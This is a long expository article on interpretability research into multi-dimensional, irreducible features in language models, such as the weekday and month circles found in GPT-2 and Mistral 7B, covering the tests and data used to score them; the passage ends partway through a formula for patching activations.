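# Irreducible multi-dimensional features and feature manifolds in language models

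## Directions, subspaces and curves in activation space

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between represent. Most of this work has assumed that each property a network represents, such as a passage being in French, has its own direction in the space of those numbers, and that a stronger presence of the property means a longer step along that direction. Some properties need more than one direction. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, and other ordered quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, lie on curves that span several directions. Researchers call such a feature multi-dimensional, and call it irreducible if it cannot be broken down into simpler features. Irreducibility has a formal definition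 and a test.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

The models discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, called its activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries, so every activation is a point in a 768-dimensional activation space. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. Işık (2026), in a set of Stanford slides titled *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, uses the name Michael Jordan as an example. If the features "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, a layer adds the vector for "plays basketball". In a toy three-dimensional space, the layer might read (1, 1, 0), add (0, 0, 1), and pass (1, 1, 1) to the next layer.

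A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the standard picture, the activation is a weighted sum, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a vector of length one for one feature and each a is that feature's strength. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the dot product of x and v₁ (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is roughly a₁ if the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular. For example, if the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 0.5) has the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 0.5.

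If there are more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be exactly perpendicular. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. In its toy experiment, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active, but it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90 percent of the time.

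It matters that features are rarely active together because, when their directions are crowded, different combinations can produce the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Red at one-third strength lands on (0.33, 0), but so does salmon, made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two colours can be present at a time, the ambiguity disappears, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

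A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a vector from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of dictionary elements in use. Given the point (0.5, 0.87) from the colour example, a good SAE would output strengths of 1 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue. In real models the elements are often easy to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, an element for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased that element's strength, the model's text shifted toward the subject of the bridge.

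Unlike an SAE, a linear probe needs labels. It learns one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum predicts a quantity the researcher has chosen. For example, a probe with weights (2, −1) outputs 5 for the point (3, 1). The result can depend on which quantity the researcher chooses. For OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move lists of the board game Othello, Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white stones were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent.

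Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The points (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3.1) vary almost entirely along one direction, so the first component is enough to describe them well. PCA is the usual way to show activations with hundreds of dimensions on a two-dimensional plot.

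Probes and PCA show that information is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this with activation patching. For example, they might run a model on "Two days from Monday is", replace the part of the activation that seems to encode Monday with the same part recorded when the prompt said Friday, and check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday.

These tools use "direction" in several senses, which are easy to confuse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a vector added to an activation and a vector of probe weights are different objects, even though both are lists of the same length. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the next layer to compensate, the model computes the same function as before. The added vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe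 (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same value. PCA is even more sensitive to this change, because doubling the coordinate also doubles its standard deviation, which can change the ranking of the components.

### Two claims under one name

The assumption behind most of this is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers trace their definition back to Elhage and colleagues, who call a representation linear if features correspond to directions and several features present together appear as the weighted sum of their directions. They had good reason to expect this, because each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

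*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, May 2024) challenged the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all representations in large language models are one-dimensional lines. It reported features with other shapes, including circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Despite its title, the paper still writes an activation as a sum over features, x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, but each f can be a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and each V is a matrix that places that list in its own small subspace. For a circle in GPT-2 small, f has two entries and V has 768 rows and two columns.

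Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, replied in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He took the blame for the confusion, writing that the old definition "conflates two importantly different claims": that features are one-dimensional, and that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning they add and scale. *Toy Models* had pointed readers to an appendix on multi-dimensional features, but the team never published it. Olah thought linearity was far more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to read a network's weights are open again.

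A circle contradicts only the first claim. When the paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues appeared at the ICLR conference, its title had become *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and the added word "One-Dimensionally" limits the challenge to that claim.

The second claim has also failed, in a different kind of network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a string of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in layers like an onion's, so any direction cuts through several layers at once. Networks with 128 units or more learned ordinary linear subspaces. Lee and colleagues list both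 the onions and the weekday circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a linear direction, but only the onions also violate addition and scaling. So far the onions come from a toy task, and it would take much more evidence to show that large language models rely on anything similar.

### Rays, cones and angles

Olah's version of linearity has two conditions. The first, composition as addition, means that when two features are present together, the activation is the sum of the vectors each would produce alone. The second, intensity as scaling, means that a feature produces a longer vector in the same direction when it is more strongly present.

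For a one-dimensional feature, this gives the same picture as before. For a curve, the second condition restricts the shape. Let m(z) be the vector that represents the value z (Tuesday, for example) at full strength. At strength a, the vector must then be a·m(z), so as a increases from zero, this point moves away from the origin along a ray. The rays for all the values on the curve form a cone. Its tip, where the strength is zero, is at the origin, or at some fixed offset if the layer adds a constant.

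Two values of a feature can't lie on the same ray from the origin. If m(z′) were twice m(z), then z′ at half strength and z at full strength would be the same vector, and no later layer could distinguish them. Because the vector's length encodes strength, only its direction can encode the value. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius one, they are 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Tuesday at half strength is (0.31, 0.39), which is closer to the centre but at the same angle, whereas moving from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the angle.

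Under Olah's conditions, even a simple quantity like temperature needs at least two dimensions. A line through the origin contains only two rays, so it cannot represent both a quantity's strength and which of many values it has. If temperature is stored as a multiple of one vector, twenty degrees at half strength is indistinguishable from ten degrees at full strength. A second dimension fixes this. If ten degrees is (1, 0.1) and twenty is (1, 0.2), then twenty degrees at half strength is (0.5, 0.1), which points in a different direction from ten degrees.

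Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write an activation as the sum of ρ(x)·v(x) over the features present, where ρ is a non-negative strength and v is a unit vector whose direction depends on the feature's value. If each feature's v is constant, the formula reduces to the earlier one-dimensional hypothesis.

Engels and colleagues do not require the scaling condition. Their first example of a feature maps whole-number tokens to equally spaced points on a line, where position represents the value and nothing separate represents strength. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that code presence from features that code a value. The condition seems hardest to justify for the second kind, because a token either is the number 7 or it isn't, and it is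 hard to say what a weaker 7 would be.

For the first condition, features can be added with little interference if each cone lies in a subspace almost perpendicular to the others. Olah describes this as sufficient but not strictly necessary. Features with more dimensions take up more room. The number of single directions that fit almost perpendicularly into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Engels and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for subspaces, but they divide the exponent by the square of the feature's dimension, so the exponent is a quarter as large if all features are two-dimensional. They add that this is a worst case, because many features in a real model may have only one dimension.

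The older evidence from probes still holds, because a probe for Tuesday needs only the direction of Tuesday's ray. But the readings are less clean than they would be for separate features. In the circle above, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out the right day as long as every day is at full strength. Monday at double strength reads 1.25 and wrongly triggers the Tuesday probe.

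Partly for this reason, Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he was not sure how to state it or whether it belonged in the definition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives one reason to include it. If a linear function can read off two features with small error, those features can feed a pair of neurons whose outputs represent "both" and "either" in equally readable form. Features that can only be separated by a flat boundary do not compose. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, make the condition, which they call linear accessibility, one of the hypothesis's two claims, alongside linear representation.

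### One coordinate, several dimensions

A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a feature's vectors trace as the feature's value changes. Other authors use "manifold" for the set of all activations a network can produce, or for the cloud of activations from one class of inputs, such as pictures of dogs, but the word has neither meaning here.

Such a manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, which often differ. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle θ locates any point on it, and embedding dimension two, because it lies in a plane. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) is also a closed loop with intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding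 dimension is six, because no five-dimensional flat subspace contains it.

The extra bends change the geometry even when they are small enough to be mistaken for noise. If the last four of those numbers are shrunk to a third of their size, the first two principal components account for 82 percent of the variance and show a perfect circle. But two points 30 degrees apart on the six-dimensional curve have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) of 0.75, compared with 0.87 on a plain circle, so a later layer can tell neighbours apart more easily. Olah warned about mistaking such bends for noise, and this seems to have happened with the weekday and month circles. When Modell and colleagues rescaled those activations from Mistral 7B to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, the curves also rose and fell along the third.

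## Testing whether a feature subspace can be split

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, just as the circle of weekdays does, so a quantity that takes up two dimensions is not necessarily a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues looked at how the points are distributed in those dimensions to rule out two kinds of composite: independent features that happen to be active together, and features that are never active together.

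### Separable features and mixtures

In their definition, a d-dimensional feature is a function f that maps a subset of the possible inputs to vectors of d numbers. The feature is active on that subset. For instance, the feature for whole numbers is active only on number tokens. Some numbers are more common in text than others, so the feature's values have a probability distribution p, which is taken only over inputs where the feature is active.

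To see whether f splits, we rotate it and shift it, then cut the resulting list of numbers in two:

Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation, c is a constant vector, a is the first few coordinates and b is the rest. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and cutting point makes it separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise.

A feature is separable if p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), which means that knowing a gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues give the example of the latitude and longitude of place names, which are both active whenever the text names a place but which they treat as independent facts about it. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud is always separable, even when it is tilted, because rotating the axes can remove the correlation, and for a Gaussian no correlation means independence. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, rotating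 the axes by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1.8 and 0.2.

A feature is a mixture if

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

where w is between 0 and 1, δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, and the two parts never overlap. In a plane, this means that a share w of the points lies exactly on some line and the others lie off it. The example is a one-hot encoding of dog breeds, which gives each breed its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. A token about a poodle uses only the poodle coordinate, so the breeds are separate features that take turns. In a true multi-dimensional feature, Engels and colleagues expect the points to spread out through the whole space, with no part of it where they concentrate.

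Allowing only rotations can affect whether a feature counts as separable. Suppose the points fill a square evenly, so that the two coordinates are independent. Stretching the square along one diagonal turns it into a rhombus, and no rotation makes the coordinates of a rhombus independent. But the next layer could undo the stretch, so the problem that Yao and colleagues raised about directions applies to separability too. Gaussians are an exception, because a stretched Gaussian is still a Gaussian and some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

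### Scoring real data

Real activations are noisy and finite in number, so they never satisfy either equation exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the two conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations and cutting points. Two fair coins have a mutual information of 0 bits if they land independently and 1 bit if they always match. A *low* S means that the feature comes apart.

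The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is a line, and the index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around any line. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, so with ε = 0.1 the band reaches a tenth of that distance to either side. A *high* M means that the feature comes apart. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, gives a simple case. If 60 percent of the tokens use only the first coordinate and 40 percent use only the second, the line along the first axis catches 60 percent of the points, so M is about 0.60.

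The estimation works in two dimensions. To estimate S, Engels and colleagues centre the points, scale them to a standard size, and try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they clip the points to a square six units wide, divide the square into a 40-by-40 grid, count the points in each cell, and calculate the mutual information from the counts. S is the smallest of the 1,000 values.

To compute M, they search for the best band by gradient descent on v and c. The number of points inside a band changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore give the band a soft edge, sharpen it gradually over 10,000 steps, and count the points with a hard edge at the end. The candidate features come from clustering a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A cluster usually spans more than two dimensions, so they run PCA on it, score the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and average the scores.

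They tested both scores on four synthetic point clouds before applying them to GPT-2. The last row of the table is for the cluster of weekday elements from GPT-2 small, projected onto its second and third principal components.

| Cloud | M | S (bits) | Reading by Engels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.64 | 0.37 | likely a mixture |
| b, a circle | 0.18 | 2.68 | irreducible |
| c | 0.08 | 0.12 | likely separable |
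| d | 0.26 | 0.25 | likely both |
| GPT-2 weekdays | 0.475 | 0.95 | more likely irreducible than typical clusters |

The paper labels cloud d irreducible in the panel heading, but the caption treats both of the cloud's scores as signs of reducibility.

The table also shows how loose the thresholds are. Cloud d counted as a likely mixture with a mixture index of 0.26, while the weekdays passed with 0.475. The weekdays passed because Engels and colleagues compared them with other GPT-2 clusters, most of which score above 0.4 on M and below 0.2 bits on S, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*. The weekday result therefore shows that the cluster ranks well against the others, which doesn't establish that it is irreducible.

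### Seven points on a heptagon

An idealised version of the weekdays can be scored by hand. Seven equally common days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The second coordinate is different for each day.

The second coordinate therefore identifies the day, and with it the first coordinate. The mutual information is then all the uncertainty there was about the first coordinate, which has one value with probability 1/7 and three values with probability 2/7:

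(1/7)·log₂ 7 + 3·(2/7)·log₂(7/2) ≈ 0.40 + 1.55 = 1.95 bits

At most other angles all seven days differ in both coordinates, which gives log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. No angle makes days coincide in both coordinates at once, so the minimum is 1.95 bits and the heptagon is far from separable.

For the mixture index, a line through any two corners catches 2/7 of the points, or 29 percent. A third corner would not fit. Even three neighbouring corners need a band 0.38 wide, and with ε = 0.1 no band that touches the heptagon is wider than about 0.27. If the points instead fill the whole circle evenly, the best band lies just inside the rim, where it covers an arc of almost 80 degrees, or about 22 percent of the points. A band through the centre would catch less than 5 percent. (The search reported 18 percent for the synthetic circle. If ε was 0.1 there too, the circle may have been noisy, or gradient descent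 may have stopped short of the best band.)

The heptagon looks like a good multi-dimensional feature by both scores, but under the strict definition it is a mixture. The line through Monday and Tuesday contains 2/7 of the probability and the other five days lie off it, which is all the definition requires. The same argument makes any feature with finitely many values reducible. But adding any amount of Gaussian noise to each corner makes the heptagon irreducible, because no line then contains any probability. Since even infinitesimal noise changes the result, the definition can't be applied literally to activations, and in practice we have to rely on the scores.

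For ideal shapes, the separability index depends on the grid used to measure it. On a perfect circle, the first coordinate determines the second up to its sign, and since the coordinates are continuous, their exact mutual information is infinite. The measured value is finite only because of the grid. With 40 by 40 cells and the paper's scaling, an ideal circle scores about 2.5 bits, close to the 2.68 reported for the synthetic circle. Each halving of the cell width adds nearly another bit, without limit, so scores from different grids are not comparable.

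S can also fall as the points come closer to a circle. Months placed at the corners of a regular twelve-sided polygon have a minimum of 1.58 bits, less than the seven days, because at some angles each month shares its first coordinate with one other month and its second coordinate with a different one. By this index the months are more separable than the days, even though both lie on a circle.

### How the data affect the answer

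The scores describe a distribution that depends on the text as well as the model. For example, latitude and longitude would be independent if places were scattered evenly over a rectangular map, but real places are on land. A city at 100 degrees west can't be at 50 degrees south, because that point is in the Pacific. An exact test on real place names would therefore find some mutual information between the two coordinates, even if the model stored and used them separately. With place names from a single rectangular region, most of that information would disappear, although the model would be the same.

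Prieto and colleagues studied a case in which the true features are known. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in blocks of Wikipedia text. Each word is a separate binary feature by construction. When the network compressed the lists to 1,000 dimensions, its vectors for the twelve months still formed a circle. PCA on the raw lists also gave a circle, because months close together in the year tend to occur in the same texts.

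The number of available dimensions also mattered. In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues varied this number while giving the network the same twelve features, whose correlations ran in a cycle. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With twelve, it came close to giving each feature its own perpendicular direction. This seems to me the most serious objection to inferring irreducibility from a point cloud, since a circle can result from correlations between separate features and too few dimensions.

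Scoring only planes makes this problem worse. Seven one-hot vectors, one per day, are as clear a mixture as the definition allows. In the six-dimensional flat space they span, a single hyperplane contains six of the seven, so M is 6/7. But there is a plane onto which they project as a regular heptagon. If each day's vector has a cosine similarity of just 0.01 with those of its two neighbours, PCA picks out that plane as its first two components. The plane holds only 34 percent of the variance, but a test inside it gives 1.95 bits and 2/7, the same scores as for a real heptagon. Averaging over more planes helps little, because the projections onto components 3 and 4 form another heptagon, with the days in a different order.

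Real data have structure beyond the first plane. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) analyses how often month names occur near each other in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The months form the expected circle in the first two principal components. In the next two, they form a second circle, which has about 44 percent as much variance and goes round twice a year, so January and July fall together. A plane that combines one component from each circle can show a different shape. For example, if the coordinates are sin θ and cos 2θ, the points lie on a parabola. These are word statistics, not a language model's activations, but an average over consecutive planes would include a plane that mixes the two circles.

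Comparing a score with scores from random data would help show how much it means. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made this point about a different geometric claim, that categories of concepts form polytopes (polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts) in a model's representation space. They found the same geometry for completely random concepts. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* includes a similar check. Its predicted positions for the months match the measured ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with an average of 0.35 over 500 random reshufflings of the month labels. Ranking a weekday cluster against other clusters in the same dictionary is a weaker check, because the other clusters have different sizes and frequencies.

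### Splitting by intervention

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They describe their definitions as "purely statistical and not intervention based" and say that the softened scores give a possibly subjective degree of reducibility. They also considered an alternative based on how the model uses the subspace.

The alternative starts from a fixed set of prompts, such as 49 questions about adding days to a weekday. Let x be the activation for one prompt and x′ the activation for another, let M now stand for the rest of the network, and let h pick out the answer. A projection P, which keeps only the part of an activation inside some subspace, defines a representation space if

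h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

for every pair of prompts. In words, if we replace only the part of x inside the subspace, the model gives the second prompt's answer. The whole activation space always qualifies, so the interesting case is a minimal representation space, one with the fewest dimensions. If the minimum is more than one, the representation is multi-dimensional. This is activation patching turned into a definition, and it does not depend on how common each day is.

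Reducibility then means that P splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that running the rest of the network on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose the Monday and Friday prompts differ only inside P, and we put Friday's values in P₁ and leave Monday's in P₂. The model must then give Friday's answer, because P₁ is a representation space, and also Monday's answer, because P₂ is one too. The definition would need repair before anyone could use it to split a subspace, although the idea of a minimal space is unaffected.

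In group theory, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as moving forward by some number of days in the week. A representation of the group assigns a matrix to each operation, and it is irreducible if there is no smaller nonzero subspace that every matrix maps to itself. When the days are arranged in a heptagon, moving forward one day rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees. No line through the centre maps to itself under that rotation, so the plane cannot be split. Engels and colleagues state without proof that their alternative definition implies this standard notion of irreducibility when the task is multiplication in a finite group.

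The heptagon is irreducible as a representation of addition, but it is also a mixture as a probability distribution. A model that only recognises individual days, such as Tuesday, can use the seven corners as seven separate features, but a model that adds days by rotation has to use the whole plane. Whether the feature can be split therefore depends on which of these the model does, and we can't determine that from the positions of the points.

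Evidence published since 2024 has strengthened the case for seven separate features. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B formed seven clusters, with nothing in the arcs between them. They also measured how strongly a small change to an early activation affects a late layer. The effect was smallest near the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes. If activations of different strength fill only such spokes, each day lies on its own line, and the distribution is a mixture of one-dimensional features even without drawing a line through two corners. Engels and colleagues had noted that their definition does not require continuity, though they expected a continuous circle to score lower on M, as it does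 in the ideal case above.

Engels and colleagues chose the statistical version because an intervention needs a task, and they wanted to find features without knowing in advance what to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) partly avoids this trade-off by sorting dictionary elements according to their effect on the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The method collects each element's effects across many contexts and first checks whether they share one direction or lie along one axis. If they do not, it looks for several stable groups of directions, and only then for a shared subspace of two or more dimensions. Engels and colleagues also try to exclude mixtures before accepting a multi-dimensional feature, but here the data points are effects on the output. According to the paper, finding several groups does not by itself establish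 that the element has several distinct behavioural roles.

An effect on the output doesn't prove that a subspace is a unit of the model's computation. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* argues that the only features we can definitively call computational primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. In large models, researchers mostly use "feature" to mean a recognisable property that they can manipulate with sensible results. The weekday plane does well by that looser standard, but each of the seven weekday directions within it might too.

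### How many such features would fit

Engels and colleagues restate superposition in terms of irreducible features, which can have several dimensions. They suppose that the sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … includes many more features than the model has dimensions. Each feature f is irreducible, has few dimensions, and is active on few inputs. The matrices V place the features in subspaces that are pairwise δ-orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds δ in absolute value. The 2024 preprint also required features to be independent wherever they are active together, but the published version drops this condition.

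For subspaces of dimension m in a space of dimension d, the largest number that fits lies between

(1/m)·e^(C₁dδ²/m²) and e^(C₂(d − m)δ²·log(1/δ))

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The published theorem prints a different upper bound, but this is the one that its proof derives.

The lower bound is proved by dividing a large set of almost perpendicular vectors into groups of m and taking the subspace spanned by each group. The small overlaps between vectors add up within a group. If the vectors overlap by at most 0.01, the proof guarantees only that two-dimensional subspaces overlap by at most about 0.02, and ten-dimensional ones by about 0.11. To keep the overlap between subspaces within the intended δ, the overlaps between vectors must be roughly m times smaller. Because δ is squared in the exponent, this reduces the exponent by a factor of roughly m².

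The upper bound holds because each subspace has room for some almost perpendicular vectors of its own, and their total across all subspaces can't exceed the number that fits in the whole space.

The two bounds are far apart. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, moving from single directions to ten-dimensional features divides the exponent of the lower bound by 100 but lowers the exponent of the upper bound by only about 1 percent. If the number of features that fit is near the lower bound, extra dimensions greatly reduce it, and training should push a model to compress each feature into as few dimensions as possible, whereas near the upper bound extra dimensions have almost no effect. Engels and colleagues use the first possibility to explain why toy networks find compact encodings, but only on the condition that the lower bound is reasonably tight.

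Neither bound accounts for how many features are active at once, which matters because small overlaps also add up across features. Garg and colleagues include this number for one-dimensional features. If at most k of m features are active, classical results on sparse signals show that a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough, provided that the decoder can be non-linear. The theorem on subspaces has no counterpart to k, so it addresses how many subspaces can fit but not how many a later layer could read at the same time.

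It is also unclear whether networks keep independent features in separate subspaces. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a toy model whose input comes from five independent sources, so the right decomposition is known. The PCA plane that best showed the state of one source also clearly separated the states of two others. Clusters of dictionary elements still recovered a fair amount of the structure, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61. If features in language models share directions in the same way, a method that looks for almost perpendicular subspaces would sometimes separate the features incorrectly, and the two indices would then be computed on the wrong point clouds.

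## Circles for days of the week and months of the year

Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for groups of similar elements. They reasoned that a two-dimensional feature should have many dictionary elements. If the weekday plane had only two, most days would need both at once, and training penalises every active element. An autoencoder with enough elements can spread many of them around the circle, so that any one day needs only a few nearby elements. Neighbouring elements then point in similar directions, so the search should group them together.

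### The search

The search starts by grouping the elements by cosine similarity, although later work found that this often groups them poorly. For each group, Engels and colleagues ran many activations through the autoencoder and set the strength of every element outside the group to zero, so the decoder rebuilt only the part of each activation that the group accounts for. They dropped activations that used no element of the group, ran PCA on the remaining reconstructions, and scored the planes spanned by consecutive principal components with the separability and mixture indices. In a test on synthetic data, half the points lay on one circle and half on another, in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, and the search recovered both circles almost exactly.

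"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped about 25,000 sparse autoencoder dictionary elements from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. The most interesting clusters represented the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle of years is surprising because 1900 does not follow 1999, so a circular plot is weak evidence that a model treats a quantity as cyclic.

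For Mistral 7B they trained their own autoencoders, each with 65,536 elements, on more than a billion tokens. That was too many elements for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each element to the two most similar to it, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each group that stayed connected as a cluster. A cut-off that is too low merges all the elements into one cluster, and one that is too high leaves every element alone, but the weekday cluster appears over a fairly wide range in between. At layer 8 the method gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected some 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also had extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

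The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components because the first component tracks how strongly the cluster is active. The reconstructed points form a cone, as expected if a vector's length encodes strength and its direction encodes the day. Suppose the points lie at a·(0.5 cos θ, 0.5 sin θ, 1), where θ is the day's angle and the strength a is 0.5 for half the tokens and 1.5 for the other half. The variance is 0.25 along the cone's axis and 0.16 along each of the other two coordinates, so the axis is the first principal component and the circle lies in the second and third. If the cone were twice as wide, the variance along each of those two coordinates would be 0.63, and the circle would lie in the first two components.

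Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The days cluster ranked 9th, the years cluster 15th and the months cluster 28th. They also ranked the clusters by each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two ranks. This put the days 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

These ranks show that the scores agree reasonably well with visual judgment, since the researchers had already picked out the three clusters by looking at plots. They don't show that a high score reliably picks out a meaningful feature, because 25 of the top 28 clusters were not among those three. Two of the 25, for the word "such" and the letter B, showed some grouping by the next token, and most of the others have no clear interpretation. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether they had failed to understand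 some of the high-scoring clusters, whether most such features need more than two dimensions, whether the clustering was too weak, or whether few such features exist.

### Calendar arithmetic

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues chose a task that depends on them, completing sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Each sum followed a short introductory sentence. Seven days and offsets of one to seven give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and offsets of one to twelve give 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the seven days or twelve months.

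| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, so the circles do not exist only to support that arithmetic. Correlations between words in ordinary text are enough to produce them. Mistral and Llama can solve many of the calendar problems, but both fail when the same problems are written in symbols, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

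The two models fail in different ways. Mistral's wrong answers are usually one day or month too early (13 of 18 for weekdays and 17 of 19 for months), as if it had counted the starting day or month as number one. Llama's weekday errors look more like a fixed guess. It answered Tuesday for every offset from one to six days after Thursday, which is correct only for an offset of five days.

The wording may also matter a great deal. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) posed the problems to the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B as questions, such as "What month is six months after August?" For offsets within one cycle, the model got 92 percent of the weekdays and 82 percent of the months right, so months were now the harder task.

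### Moving the point on the circle

A transformer's attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Engels and colleagues patched individual components and found that MLPs first process the day and the offset at their own tokens. A few attention heads then copy the results to the final token, where MLPs compute the answer. The natural place to change the day is therefore the day token in the early layers.

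They first looked for a plane in which the days form a circle. Let x be the activation at the day token, let W be the matrix that reduces it to its top five principal components, and number the days from α = 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The circular probe is the 2 × 5 matrix P that minimises the sum over all prompts of

‖PWx − circle(α)‖², where circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day to α′, they replaced x with

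x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

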